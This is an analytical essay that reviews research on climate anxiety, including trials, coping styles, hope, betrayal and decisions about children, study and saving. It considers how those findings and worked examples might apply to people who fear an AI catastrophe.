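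The interviews probably give too favourable a picture. The nine interviewees volunteered a year after treatment, when only 23 of the 60 participants had answered a follow-up questionnaire. The interviewer had also helped create the programme and worked as one of its therapists. Even so, some interviewees complained that they couldn't keep up with the weekly material, and others said they wanted to talk to a person instead of exchanging text messages.

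### Other trials, and advice nobody has tested

*A randomized controlled trial of the effect of a nature-based intervention* (Glynn, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) tested a programme at an Irish school that combined weekly online messages about the climate with a supervised field trip. The programme was meant to give teenagers the skills and motivation to respond to climate change. Half of the 86 participants received it. Their scores for these abilities rose, but so did their eco-anxiety. Teaching people what they can do about a threat may also make them think about it more.

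*Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention* describes a trial of art and philosophy sessions for younger children. Eco-anxiety fell during the study, but the sessions did not reduce it any more than the comparison condition did. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the sessions with the improvement. They also found no sign that discussing climate change made the children more anxious, though a small pilot can't rule that out.

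Researchers should keep this in mind when they read the results of the Bee Well programme for rural Australian children. In *Maintaining Resilience and Well-Being in the Era of Climate Change*, Cosh, Bartik and colleagues (2025) plan a pilot study that compares children's scores before and after treatment. This design can show whether families accept the programme, but not whether it works.

Many therapists favour acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people learn to accept painful thoughts instead of fighting them, and still act on their values. *Acceptance and commitment therapy as an approach for working with climate distress* (Williams and Samuel, 2024) analyses how it might help but reports no trial. *Digital Training for Mental Health Promotion in Young People* (Fleck, Wasmus and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for a small trial with 50 people aged 14 to 25. Half will receive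 a phone app and three sessions with a professional in addition to their usual care. The trial registry ISRCTN listed no results in July 2026. The researchers have also registered a trial of whether the training works (ISRCTN, *Efficacy of CliMACT, a digital training for mental health promotion in youth*).

There is even less evidence for group programmes. In 2021 *A Scoping Review of Interventions for the Treatment of Eco-Anxiety* found only two studies that had evaluated any treatment. One studied a group that discussed dreams, and the other studied Carbon Conversations, in which people meet to talk about cutting their emissions. Participants in both said the group had helped them act. A later review, *Mental health and psychosocial interventions in the context of climate change*, looked at 24 programmes described outside academic journals and found no formal method of evaluation reported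 for any of them.

No controlled trial appears to have tested climate cafés, single sessions of counselling, or the advice to read less climate news. They may well help some people, but a therapist who recommends them is relying on experience and general knowledge of anxiety.

### Which parts of treatment suit fear of AI

Therapists are already treating people who are worried about AI, without waiting for trials. Speaking to CBS News in September 2026, Jenny Matthews recommended a standard grounding exercise for anxiety that causes chest tightness or trouble breathing. The person names five things they can see, four they can feel, three they can hear, two they can smell and one they can taste. This moves their attention from the feared future to their present surroundings, so it should work in much the same way whatever they fear. However, it offers only short-term relief, and the fear may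 return the next morning.

The advice to limit news assumes that each alarming article renews the fear and that few contain anything the reader can use. This fits fear of AI well, because AI news is frequent and often dramatic. Matthews's husband Justin suggests that people ask why they are reading. He advises against research driven by fear, but is happy for people to read about AI to understand it. However, someone who is afraid might still need information for a decision, such as whether to take a job at an AI company, so a better question is whether an article could change what the reader does. Employees of AI companies can't avoid the subject at work, but they can stop reading about it at bedtime.

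Learning to tolerate uncertainty is useful for people who try to make themselves certain by checking forecasts or asking for reassurance, because the relief soon fades and they check again. People who fear an AI catastrophe face a lot of uncertainty, since nobody knows whether it will happen. Jenny Matthews recommends that people concentrate on what they can control "until we have more concrete, undeniable information". Concentrating on what they can control is sensible, but the word "until" might encourage someone to wait for an answer that never comes. People who are already sure that everyone will die need help with grief or with that certainty, rather than with tolerating uncertainty.

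Acting on values could help people in two ways: they live by their principles, and they reduce the harm they fear. The second carries over less well to AI. One Swedish participant bought an environmentally friendly heating system and said that it felt "really good" to act on what she felt. She may have been pleased to live by her principles or to cut her emissions. Someone who cancels a chatbot subscription can also live by their principles, but can hardly feel that they have made AI less dangerous. Sarah Ray, who wrote a book on climate anxiety, told Bloomberg News in *Climate Change Is Fueling a New Type of Anxiety, Therapists Say* (2024) that as much as half of it comes from feeling unable to do anything effective. If she is right, and the same is true of AI, people who live by their principles would still have much of their fear.

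Values need not concern the threat, though. The Week relays career-related advice that therapists should help clients anxious about AI distinguish goals from values. This advice suits fear of catastrophe even better. A father's goal of seeing his daughter graduate depends on her living another fifteen years, but he can act on the value of being an attentive father this evening, however likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

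If groups help by making people feel less alone, they should also help people who fear AI. The closest evidence comes from the young British activists and volunteers mentioned earlier, whom Thompson and colleagues followed for a year. Compared with other young people, they gained social connection and well-being over the first six months, but their climate distress also rose. By twelve months, their distress had fallen below its starting level. If that delay is real, shorter studies would miss the improvement. But the participants had chosen activism, and those who found it too upsetting may have left before the study began.

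A group for people afraid of AI could also easily raise a newcomer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, since other members might put it anywhere from 5% to 95%. Most climate groups don't have this problem. A group that meets to share feelings could ask members not to argue over the odds.

### Testing catastrophic thoughts

Cognitive behavioural therapists often ask anxious people to test their fears against evidence. When Caroline Hickman treated a child who was afraid of dogs, she introduced the child to her Labradoodle, Murphy. Suppose the child expects a 50% chance of a bite at each meeting. If that were right, the chance of ten meetings without a bite would be about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰), so ten calm meetings would give the child strong reason to lower that estimate.

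Marek, the illustration student, can't test his fear like this. Say he puts the chance that AI will kill everyone in the next thirty years at 70%, and spreads the risk evenly over the years. If *r* is the risk in any one year, then

(1 − *r*)³⁰ = 0.30, so *r* ≈ 0.04.

He thinks there is a 96% chance of getting through any given year without a catastrophe, so a safe year is what he expected and gives him almost no reason to be less afraid.

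Climate therapists have a different reason for not testing the central fear. Clinical psychologist Patrick Kennedy-Williams told Bloomberg News that treating a phobia is partly about "recalibrating" a person's sense of risk, but that this usually doesn't apply to climate change because "the threat is real". The Swedish programme took the same position. A therapist can't simply copy this approach for AI, because experts disagree about whether catastrophe is likely. If she accepts a client's 90% estimate of catastrophe as she would accept the findings of climate science, she may confirm a belief that has little evidence behind it. Reassuring the client is no safer, because she can't know that the client is wrong.

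She can still test the thoughts around the forecast. If Marek says catastrophe is certain, she can ask how he knows, given that well-informed people disagree. If he says there is no point in finishing his degree, she can point out that his own figure leaves a 30% chance that he will live and need a job. If he says he has to read every article or he will miss his chance to act, she can suggest he stop for a week and then check what he missed.

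## Interviews and classroom studies: coping, hope and betrayal

A therapist can't promise Marek that AI won't kill him, but Marek might find the danger easier to live with if he trusted somebody to deal with it. Among young people worried about climate change, those who trust scientists, campaigners and other people tend to feel slightly better and do more for the environment. Those who feel abandoned by governments tend to be more distressed. It is much less clear that trust protects the first group or that governments caused the second group's distress.

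### Three ways of coping

Psychologists use "coping" for any conscious effort to manage stress, whether or not it works. The Swedish researcher Maria Ojala asked 348 schoolchildren, teenagers and university students how they dealt with worry about climate change. *Understanding the Spectrum of Anxiety Responses to Climate Change*, a review of qualitative research, lists their strategies under three headings:

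- Problem-focused coping means working on the threat itself. A child might look up what she can do about emissions and discuss it with her parents.
- Emotion-focused coping usually means trying to get rid of the bad feeling. A teenager might tell himself that the problem is exaggerated, or put on a film when the subject comes up.
- Meaning-focused coping means finding grounds for hope, trust or purpose without denying the threat. A student might remind herself that far more people take climate change seriously than when her parents were young.

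The reviewers praised the study's response rate and age range, but noted that it described its sampling poorly and that nobody had validated the findings.

The idea of meaning-focused coping comes from research on people under strain they can't end, such as those caring for a dying partner. *How do children cope with global climate change* (Ojala, 2012) argues that climate change is similar, because nobody can solve it alone or soon, but people still need to do something about it.

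### What Swedish pupils reported

Ojala turned statements from her earlier studies into a questionnaire and gave it to 293 twelve-year-olds, in class but with their teachers out of the room. The section on emotion-focused coping covered only playing down the threat and not caring about it. *Coping with Climate Change among Adolescents* (Ojala, 2013) repeated the study with 321 older pupils. The table gives the correlations from both studies.

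| Outcome | Pupils | Problem-focused | Playing down the threat | Meaning-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-environmental behaviour | Twelve-year-olds | 0.70 | −0.38 | 0.29 |
| | Adolescents | 0.68 | −0.49 | 0.30 |
| Anxious and low feelings | Twelve-year-olds | 0.19 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| | Adolescents | 0.18 | No clear link | No clear link |
| Satisfaction with life | Twelve-year-olds | No clear link | No clear link | 0.22 |
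| | Adolescents | No clear link | No clear link | 0.18 |

Pupils who used problem-focused coping did the most for the environment but felt somewhat worse. Among twelve-year-olds with the same level of worry about climate change, the link between this coping style and low feelings disappeared. Ojala accepts that her data fit two explanations. Looking for solutions may make children worry, because they have so little control over what their families do, or anxious children may worry more and therefore look harder for solutions.

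The correlation of 0.70 is partly circular because a child who urges friends to help the environment scores on both measures. The problem-focused coping statements include one about talking to family and friends about what people can do, and the behaviour questions include one about trying to influence friends to care more for the environment.

Meaning-focused coping looks better in the table because it was associated with more action and greater satisfaction with life. Adolescents who used it more also worried more about climate change (a correlation of 0.33 in *Coping with Climate Change among Adolescents*), so it wasn't a form of denial. But its links with well-being were small, and the older group showed no link with low feelings. Its link with behaviour also faded once Ojala controlled for problem-focused coping.

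Ojala's most interesting result is that problem-focused twelve-year-olds felt more anxious and low mainly when they used little meaning-focused coping. Among children who used little of it, those one standard deviation above average on problem-focused coping had more of these feelings than those one standard deviation below, by about 2 × 0.44 = 0.88 standard deviations. Among children who used a lot, the gap was only about 2 × 0.10 = 0.20, which could easily be chance. Ojala suggests that teachers encourage trust and positive thinking alongside practical action. This is plausible, but a cheerful temperament or a secure home could make a child both more trusting and less miserable.

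### Two kinds of hope

Ojala also distinguishes between two kinds of hope. According to *Climate distress and social identity*, constructive hope consists of trust in other actors, trust in the efforts of ordinary people, and a more positive view of the situation that still accepts the threat. Hope based on denial depends on thinking that there is no serious problem. A poll that asked only whether people had hope would not distinguish a woman who is hopeful because her city is building tram lines from a man who is hopeful because he thinks scientists exaggerate.

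In surveys of 723 Swedish teenagers and 381 young adults, people with more constructive hope did more for the environment, even after Ojala controlled for values, knowledge and social influence. People with more denial-based hope did less.

Later research supports the distinction between the two kinds of hope more than it supports the idea that raising hope makes people act. *Hopium or empowering hope* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) pooled 46 studies, some of them Ojala's. Engagement, which included behaviour, willingness to act and support for climate policy, correlated at −0.40 with hope based on denial and at 0.40 with hope about taking action oneself. However, constructive hope is largely about trusting others rather than taking action oneself, and general hope about climate change correlated with engagement at only 0.13.

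When researchers tried to raise hope, engagement rose by only 0.08 standard deviations. The average person who received a hopeful message was more engaged than about 53% of people who did not. Messages that society could solve the problem had even less effect. Two longer programmes seemed much more effective, but both only compared people before and after, without a control group. Geiger and colleagues also found that, after excluding one outlier, the messages that raised hope most were not the ones that raised engagement most. Hope may therefore be a by-product of whatever makes a message work. They didn't analyse whether hope relieves distress, which matters more to a therapist.

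Constructive hope is also hard to tell from wishful thinking. *Considering the role of behaviors in sustainability and climate change education* describes naive optimism as the assumption that people can solve the problem and probably will, and reports that naive optimists also do more for the environment. Ojala's meaning-focused scale includes the statement "I have faith in humanity; we can fix all problems", which pupils may agree with whether or not they have good reasons.

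### Can anyone teach constructive hope?

*Hope in the Face of Climate Change* found that Swedish high school students with more constructive hope tended to think that their teachers respected students' negative emotions and talked about solutions. NAAEE, an environmental education association, says in its summary that boys more often saw their teachers as dismissive and "therefore" had more hope based on denial. The study can't show that the teachers' responses caused the denial, since a boy who says in class that climate change is a hoax may well get a dismissive answer.

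The Canadian trial of art and philosophy sessions mentioned earlier was a more direct test. For seven weeks, children aged 9 to 12 drew, sculpted and discussed themes such as hope and despair. The researchers expected meaning-focused coping to increase, but *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention* reports that it did not increase more than it did among children on a waiting list. With 87 children from one school, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also can't show whether meaning-focused coping protects children, because the sessions didn't produce more of it.

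In *From anxiety to coping*, Schuitema and Lacchia (2025) compared how 231 Irish primary school pupils dealt with climate change and Covid. They suggest that the children found it harder to use coping strategies for climate change because it felt more distant. Ojala's model still needs testing outside Sweden, according to *Meaning making and fostering radical hope*.

People may get more hope from real events than from lessons. Participants in *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change through qualitative approaches* often said they felt hopeful when they saw other people starting to care and changing their habits. *Hope and climate-change engagement from a psychological perspective*, a review, argues that collective action can lead to constructive hope and that optimistic messages aren't enough. If so, a teacher might do better to invite someone from a successful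 local campaign than to tell pupils to stay positive.

### Betrayal and moral injury

Trust can also make matters worse if the people or institutions someone relies on let them down. The psychologists Carly Smith and Jennifer Freyd use the term institutional betrayal for the harm people feel when an institution they depend on for protection fails to protect them or adds to the harm. A student whose university ignores her report of an assault may suffer from the neglect as well as from the assault, because she depended on the university to protect her.

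Moral injury is the distress people feel after doing or witnessing something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. It does not require dependence on others for protection. For example, a soldier who fires on civilians may suffer it even though nobody has failed to protect him.

Young people often describe climate change in terms of betrayal. Hickman and colleagues cite an interview study in which young people spoke of being "stranded by the generational gap" and "betrayed and angry". *Exploring eco-anxiety in Italian adolescents* says that adolescents connect their eco-anxiety with how little adults and governments seem to care. In a University of Bath press release about the ten-country youth survey, Mitzi Tan, a 23-year-old from the Philippines, recalls growing up afraid of drowning in her own bedroom. She traces climate anxiety to a "deep-set feeling of betrayal" and says that young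 people need justice.

In the same press release, Beth Irving, a 19-year-old activist from Cardiff, says she put great effort into protests, saw little result, and would hide away and think "None of this is enough". She seems more exhausted than betrayed, though she too thinks it is damaging to leave the problem to the young. Activists may be quicker than other people to blame governments, so their accounts don't show how common either feeling is.

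### What the ten-country survey measured

Hickman and colleagues asked their 10,000 respondents whether governments were "betraying me and/or future generations", and 58.5% said yes. They also built a betrayal scale from ratings of how anguished, abandoned, afraid, angry, ashamed and belittled people felt when they thought about governments' responses to climate change. A reassurance scale covered feeling reassured, valued, protected and hopeful. On scales from 1 to 5, betrayal averaged 2.70, below the midpoint of 3, and reassurance averaged 2.22. Betrayal was higher than reassurance in every country.

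None of the six ratings includes the word "betrayed". "Abandoned" comes close, but someone could feel afraid or anguished about government policy without feeling betrayed. The scale's correlation of 0.43 with worry about climate change is unsurprising because the scale partly measures fear.

The stronger evidence is that, among equally worried people, those who scored higher on betrayal had more negative thoughts, such as "humanity is doomed", with a correlation of 0.32. Hickman and colleagues conclude that governments' failure to act is contributing to young people's distress. But they surveyed everyone only once, and people who already feel hopeless may judge governments more harshly.

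### Betrayed and reassured at once

The survey's results on daily life are harder to explain. People who said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives scored higher on betrayal (a correlation of 0.25), but also on reassurance (0.21). If feeling let down by governments causes the harm, young people who feel reassured should report less of it.

Differences between the ten countries could be part of the reason. The table shows six of them.

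| Country | Betrayal | Reassurance | Reported harm to daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2.95 | 2.70 | 74% |
| Philippines | 2.90 | 2.59 | 74% |
| Nigeria | 2.42 | 2.13 | 66% |
| Finland | 2.36 | 2.30 | 31% |
| Britain | 2.69 | 2.20 | 28% |
| United States | 2.54 | 2.06 | 26% |

Most of the 0.21 correlation between reassurance and harm must come from differences between people in the same country. Indians and Filipinos scored high on everything, which would push up both correlations even if reassurance and harm were unrelated within each country. But if only the averages of the ten countries varied together, the pooled correlation between reassurance and harm would be at most about 0.07.

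Answering style is a more likely explanation. In India, 50.5% of respondents said that governments "can be trusted" on climate change, and 67.4% said that they were "lying about the effectiveness" of their actions. These figures add up to 117.9%, so at least 17.9% of respondents said yes to both. Some may have had different governments in mind, because each statement covered both "my government" and "other governments". Others were probably agreeing with whatever they read.

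A similar habit could affect the ratings. Betrayal and reassurance should pull in opposite directions, but their correlation was almost zero (−0.02). Suppose the real correlation is −0.3, and a share *s* of the variation in each score comes from a general habit of choosing high or low answers. Then

−0.3 × (1 − *s*) + *s* = −0.02, so *s* ≈ 0.22.

If the same habit accounts for as much of the variation in answers about daily life, it would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.22 between harm and reassurance. It would also produce 0.22 between harm and betrayal, which is nearly all of the reported 0.25. The −0.3 is a guess, but the calculation shows that a moderate habit of this kind could explain both results.

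The correlation could also reflect real feelings. A young Filipino who has lived through a typhoon might be grateful for his own government's relief work, furious with richer countries, and still unable to sleep when it rains. He can't report the first two feelings separately, because one question covers both "my government" and "other governments". People who follow climate politics closely may also have more reasons to feel both hope and anger.

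The most dependable evidence for Hickman and colleagues' view comes from a different score, based on nine yes/no statements about governments, five favourable and four unfavourable. The score runs from 9 (most favourable) to 18, and the average was 14.96. Someone who said yes to everything would score 13, so they would look more satisfied with governments than average, but they would also agree with every negative thought. Automatic agreement should therefore weaken the link between harsh views of governments and negative thoughts, yet the two still correlated at 0.19 among equally worried people. Young people who think governments are failing therefore seem gloomier about the future. The score doesn't support the claim about daily life, because people with harsher views reported slightly less harm (−0.10), though automatic agreement may explain that.

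Researchers could test the causal claim by surveying the same people before and after a government adopts or abandons a major climate law. They would need to ask about that government separately and use the word "betrayed".

### Whom to trust about AI

Constructive hope about AI requires somebody to trust. One of Ojala's statements is about trusting scientists to find a solution. Climate scientists who warn about emissions don't usually work for oil companies, but some of the people warning about AI work, or recently worked, for the companies that build it. Marek might trust a safety researcher's honesty and still doubt that her employer would let her stop a profitable product. Independent researchers avoid that problem, but they may know less about what the companies are doing.

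Ojala's statement that more and more people take the problem seriously is easier to adapt. When public interest in AI risk jumped in September 2026, Marek could have taken it as a sign that people were starting to take the risk seriously. The Australians often drew hope from growing awareness of climate change. But Marek would have learned about the growing awareness of AI risk from the same news that frightened him, and it would reassure him only if he thought the public could influence what happens.

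Hope based on denial is much harder to identify when the threat is AI. A pupil who says that people exaggerate climate change is rejecting findings that scientists broadly agree on. Someone who says the same about AI catastrophe may have read the arguments carefully and found them weak, as some experts do. If researchers reused Ojala's scale with "AI" in place of "climate change", they would count this person as playing down a threat. Researchers should ask people why they are not worried, and distinguish "I have considered the arguments and don't find them convincing" from "I prefer not to think about it".

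Ojala warns teachers against encouraging naive trust, but also against extreme cynicism about politicians and scientists, which often leaves pupils feeling helpless. A therapist could take the same approach with Marek by asking what a company or regulator would have to do to earn some of his trust. He might say that outsiders should be able to test new models and publish their findings. He could then check whether that happens, and he might conclude that nobody has earned his trust yet.

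In that case, he could still cope by finding a purpose, which doesn't depend on trusting anyone. Among Ojala's twelve-year-olds, a sense of purpose in life also weakened the link between problem-focused coping and feeling low. But among children who used little problem-focused coping, those with a stronger sense of purpose felt slightly worse. Ojala thinks the second result may be spurious.

### Betrayal by AI companies and governments

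Marek's complaint that AI companies say their product could kill everyone "and they build it anyway" sounds like betrayal, but it fits Smith and Freyd's concept only if he relied on the companies for protection. Most people don't rely on AI companies in this way, so their reaction may be ordinary anger, or moral injury at having to watch. A company that asks for the public's trust on the grounds that it is more careful than its competitors creates something closer to dependence. If it then broke a safety promise, people who had believed it could reasonably feel betrayed, while those who never did might only feel that their suspicions were confirmed.

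If an AI company has publicly warned of the danger, it is harder to excuse the company as ignorant, which should increase the sense of betrayal. But the warning also shows some honesty, and someone who believes that the company can build AI safely may see the company as a protector.

Governments fit the concept better, because people depend on them for protection from dangers they can't avoid on their own. A citizen who thinks AI is likely to kill her children may feel abandoned by a government that declines to regulate it, while a neighbour who considers the risk negligible may think the government has shown good sense. Researchers who survey people about betrayal would therefore have to ask how likely they think the catastrophe is, or they could mistake disagreement about the risk for differences in trust.

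Moral injury probably applies most directly to people who work at AI companies. An engineer who believes her work could help kill everyone, but stays because of her salary or her colleagues, is taking part in something she may consider deeply wrong. Reassuring her that her feelings are normal would not address this.

This is all a hypothesis drawn from climate research, but an experiment could test part of it. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about one of three fictional AI companies. The first warns that its product might cause a catastrophe but keeps building it, the second builds the same product without a warning, and the third warns and stops. If readers felt more betrayed by the first company than by the second, that would suggest the warning itself makes people feel more betrayed. If they felt less betrayed, that would suggest companies spare people some distress by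 speaking openly about the danger, at least until they break a promise.

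## Decisions about having children and planning ahead

People who doubt that anyone will prevent a catastrophe may wonder whether to have children, finish a degree or save for old age. Many young people say that climate change makes them hesitate to have children, but studies that follow people for years give only mixed evidence that those who hesitate go on to have fewer. Fear of AI catastrophe could affect a wider range of plans, because some people expect the catastrophe before a student starting university today would be established in a career.

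### What young people say

In the ten-country survey by Hickman and colleagues, 39.1% of respondents said climate change made them "hesitant to have children", ranging from 23.2% in Nigeria to 47.6% in Brazil. This was the least common of the seven negative thoughts on the survey's list.

Fear of the future doesn't explain very well why hesitancy about having children differs between countries. In Nigeria, 70% found the future frightening and 23% were hesitant to have children, while in Finland 56% found it frightening and 42% were hesitant. This may be partly because remaining childless is harder in some places than in others.

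Lewandowski and colleagues asked young Americans in 2023 how much climate change made them think various things about their own lives. The table shows the share who answered at least "moderately". The figures by political party cover only respondents aged 18 to 25.

| Thought | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change will influence where I choose to live | 69.4% | 78.9% | 57.8% |
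| I question whether the work I put into my education will matter | 59.5% | 68.1% | 51.0% |
| I question whether the work I put into my career or job will matter | 57.9% | 66.1% | 47.2% |
| I'm hesitant to have children | 52.3% | 62.5% | 37.9% |

The 2021 figure for hesitation among Americans was 35.6%, but it came from a yes/no question and isn't directly comparable.

More people expected climate change to affect where they live than whether they have children. This makes sense because most young people will move at some point anyway, and choosing a cooler or drier place makes them safer without requiring them to give up much.

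Some people evidently keep studying despite doubting that their education will matter. In the sample, 59.5% questioned whether it would and 54.7% were students, so at least 14% of respondents were in both groups. Neither survey shows how many respondents had wanted children in the first place, and a 17-year-old who says she is hesitant to have children may not have given it much thought.

### Fear for the child, emissions and politics

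*Climate change, mental health, and reproductive decision-making*, a systematic review of 13 studies, sorts people's reasons into four groups. The most common was worry about the life a child would have, which appeared in four of the six interview-based or similar studies. Some people in these studies expected society to collapse.

Others worried about the harm the child would do to the planet. Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood (2024), in *Are environmental concerns deterring people from having children?*, cite an estimate that having one fewer child saves 58.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with 2.4 tonnes for living without a car. The 58.6 tonnes include a share of the emissions of later descendants, so the figure would be much smaller if those descendants burned less fuel than people do now.

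Powdthavee and colleagues also describe a survey of 607 Americans aged 27 to 45 who were already taking climate change into account in decisions about children. About 60% were very or extremely concerned about the carbon footprint of having a child, and 96% about the wellbeing of the children they had or might have. These percentages show which concern was more common in this group, but not how common either is among Americans in general.

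Worrying about the emissions from having children can lead to a different decision than worrying that the children will suffer. A couple concerned about emissions can have one child instead of three and give up flying. If they expect any child of theirs to suffer, they have a reason to have none, and giving up flying won't do much to change their minds.

Political motives can lead people to have children or to avoid having them. Some participants in the reviewed studies thought that raising a child would take energy away from climate activism. Others planned to raise environmentalists, or feared that if people who cared about the climate stopped having children, conservatives would outnumber them. Groups such as BirthStrike have presented refusing to have children as a way to pressure governments, but only two participants across the 13 studies gave this as a reason.

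The fourth motive appeared in Zambia and Ethiopia, where families depend on rain to grow their food. Most interviewees wanted fewer children so they could feed them in a drought, but a few Zambian men wanted more, to help with the farm work.

The reviewers report that in 12 of the 13 studies, greater concern was associated with less favourable attitudes to having children or a wish to have fewer. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because two of the studies used the same American survey and some of the others interviewed people who had already decided against children for environmental reasons.

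The three studies that measured how many children people intended to have, or thought ideal, had conflicting results. One found that Canadians who worried about pollution and health intended to have fewer children, while another found no clear link in the European Union. In the third, in Slovakia, the result depended on whether the question was about families in general or the respondent's own. A separate study, *The association between women’s climate change anxiety, awareness of maternal–fetal health impacts*, found only a weak relationship between women's climate anxiety and the desire to avoid pregnancy.

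The results may conflict partly because "concern" covers several things. In another Canadian study, people whose environmental concern was mainly for themselves or for humanity were more positive about having children, while those concerned mainly for nature were less positive. A survey that combines these kinds of concern could produce different results depending on who answers it.

### Do worried people have fewer children?

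Powdthavee and colleagues used records from the British household study Understanding Society to see which of 1,972 people without children in 2012 to 2014 became parents over the next six years. People entirely unconcerned about environmental behaviour were just over 50% more likely to have had a child than deeply committed environmentalists. The researchers controlled for factors including age, income, education, marriage, mental health and optimism.

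This is better evidence than a statement of intentions, but the main measure was a set of habits, such as switching off lights, taking the bus and flying less, rather than anxiety itself. Someone who rents a small flat in a city and has no car will score well on several of these, and may put off having children because of the flat. Powdthavee and colleagues also acknowledge that people who value independence over possessions may both live greener lives and want fewer children. The comparison is between the two ends of the scale, so the difference between more typical people would be smaller.

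Six years is also too short to show whether people had decided against children or were waiting. *Too Worried about the Environment to Have Children?* (Peters, Striessnig and colleagues, 2023), a German working paper, used annual surveys from 1984 to 2020, so it could follow people for much longer. It found no significant relationship between concern about the environment and whether or when people had a first child, except that concerned people born before 1970 had children later.

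The German result fits the idea that worry alone has little effect on whether people have children, while a way of life built around environmental values may have more. But it is weak evidence about today's twenty-year-olds. One of the study's tests was whether concern at ages 16 to 23 predicted parenthood by 40, and only people born by 1980 had turned 40 when the data ended. When they were young, Germans worried more about acid rain and the Chernobyl nuclear accident than about climate change.

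The share of Germans with major environmental concerns also fell from 62% in 1989 to 23% by the end of the 1990s, then rose to 46% by 2019. Someone who is too worried to consider children at 20 may therefore feel differently at 30, when the decision is more pressing.

In *The role of parental identity in experiencing climate change anxiety* (2025), Pinho found almost no correlation (0.01) between climate anxiety and number of children among 2,055 Portuguese parents. This can't settle the question either, because a sample of parents leaves out people who had no children because of climate change. The parents were also 51 on average, so most had probably finished having children before climate anxiety was widely discussed.

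### Climate change among other reasons

Climate change was seldom the only consideration for interviewees in the 13 studies in deciding whether to have children. They also mentioned money and what their partners wanted. Powdthavee and colleagues describe a Chinese study of young, educated people who were very worried about the future their children would face, but ranked climate change well below family income and the opportunities they would give up by raising a child.

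It is easy to exaggerate the role of climate change in decisions about having children. *Climate change, mental health, and reproductive decision-making* reports that in a 2018 New York Times poll of Americans aged 20 to 45, 33% of childless respondents named worry about climate change as a reason for not having children. That figure actually describes people who had, or expected to have, fewer children than they considered ideal. Among those who had no children and didn't want any or weren't sure, it was 11%.

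A review cited by Powdthavee and colleagues found that people tend to postpone having children when unemployment rises, but that this rarely has much effect on how many children a generation eventually has. Climate worry might likewise lead people to delay having children rather than forgo them. But recessions end within a few years, and people who wait for the climate to recover may become too old to have children.

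### Children and forecasts about AI

A baby adds practically nothing to the danger from AI, so the motive of avoiding a child's emissions has no close equivalent. Fear for the child still applies, and it was the more common of the two motives among the 607 Americans. Political motives could also apply. For example, a researcher who thinks the next five years will decide whether AI is safe might postpone having children to work on safety.

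Someone afraid of climate change usually imagines a child growing up in a harsher world, while someone who expects AI to cause extinction imagines a happy child who dies young, along with everyone else. Some people will think a short, happy life is better than none, and others that it would be wrong to have a child they expect to lose. Climate surveys are little help in predicting how many people would take each view.

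Waiting to have children is also more attractive to people who expect to learn soon whether a catastrophe will happen. Suppose two women, aged 26 and 38, both believe that by 2036 it will be clear whether humanity survives AI, and both decide to wait. If the forecast is wrong, the younger woman will have lost some time but can still try for a child at 36, while the older woman will probably have lost her chance to have one. Surveys should therefore ask people their age and when they expect a catastrophe, as well as how likely they think it is.

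Individual cases are a poor guide to how often AI forecasts change people's plans. If one in 10,000 students left university because of AI, a country with ten million students would have 1,000 such students. A newspaper could interview a different one every day for more than two years, and its readers could easily conclude that students were leaving in large numbers. Reporters are also most likely to find such people in online forums about AI risk, or among those who work on it. And a student who was already failing may blame AI because that is less embarrassing.

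Researchers could get a better idea of how AI affects people's plans by asking a random sample about their plans for children, study and savings before mentioning AI, and then asking what had changed those plans in the past year. The list of possible reasons should include AI alongside money, housing and not having found a partner. They should repeat the survey when AI is less in the news, and later use university and birth records to check what people actually did.

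### A four-year degree under three forecasts

Suppose Leila is 20 and has a place on a four-year degree. Fees and lost wages will cost her $100,000. If the degree keeps its value, she will earn an extra $250,000 over her career, in today's money. She is worried that AI will soon do graduates' work so well that the degree won't raise her pay at all. If *p* is the chance of that, her expected gain from studying is

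(1 − *p*) × $250,000 − $100,000.

The table also shows a less lucrative degree that costs the same but would bring in only $150,000. All the dollar amounts are invented.

| Chance that the degree loses its value | Degree worth $250,000 | Degree worth $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | gain of $137,500 | gain of $42,500 |
| 20% | gain of $100,000 | gain of $20,000 |
| 50% | gain of $25,000 | loss of $25,000 |

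On average, the first degree is worth taking unless Leila puts the chance above 60%, and the second is worth taking unless she puts it above 33%. A forecast that should hardly affect one student's decision could therefore be a good reason for another to do something else. Leila might also care about more than the average. If she would have to borrow the $100,000, a 50% chance of being left with the debt and no extra pay could make even the first degree too risky.

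The figures are calculated as if the degree became worthless on the day she graduates. If the extra pay were spread evenly over forty years but stopped after ten, she would still receive a quarter of it, or $62,500. At 50%, her expected gain from the first degree would then be $56,250 instead of $25,000.

She can also start and change her mind. Suppose she takes the second degree at 50%, pays $25,000 for the first year, and by then can tell whether it will keep its value. If it will, she finishes and comes out $50,000 ahead. If it won't, she leaves and has lost $25,000. Her expected gain is

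0.5 × $50,000 − 0.5 × $25,000 = $12,500,

so a bad bet has become a fairly good one. In reality a year probably won't tell her for certain, but the chance to leave is still worth something.

The case for finishing gets stronger with every year she completes, because she can't recover the money already spent. With one year left, the second degree would cost another $25,000 and could still bring in $150,000, so she should finish unless she thinks the chance that it loses its value is above 83%.

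Extinction affects the decision differently from a fall in graduate pay. If everyone dies soon after Leila graduates, the money she would have saved by not going to university is no use to her either. Her choice then depends mostly on how she would rather spend the next four years, and she might well prefer to go.

Even a very gloomy forecast can leave a lot of time to use a degree. Marek, the illustration student, puts the chance of extinction within thirty years at 70%, or about 4% a year. If he has one year of his course left, he should expect to live through about 16 of the 29 years that would follow it. He has better reason to worry about whether he will find paid work as an illustrator.

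### Savings and decisions that are hard to undo

People who expect to lose their jobs to AI have a reason to save more, while those who expect AI to kill them have a reason to save less. Many people fear both, so researchers who ask only whether AI has changed people's saving could find no average effect even if individuals were saving much more or much less.

Retirement savings can be worthwhile even for someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously. Suppose an employer matches whatever a worker pays into her pension, so that $100 of her pay becomes $200. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that she won't live to collect the $200, it is worth $160 to her on average, ignoring investment growth and tax. Spending the $100 now would be better only if she put that chance above 50%, or needed the money much more today than in retirement.

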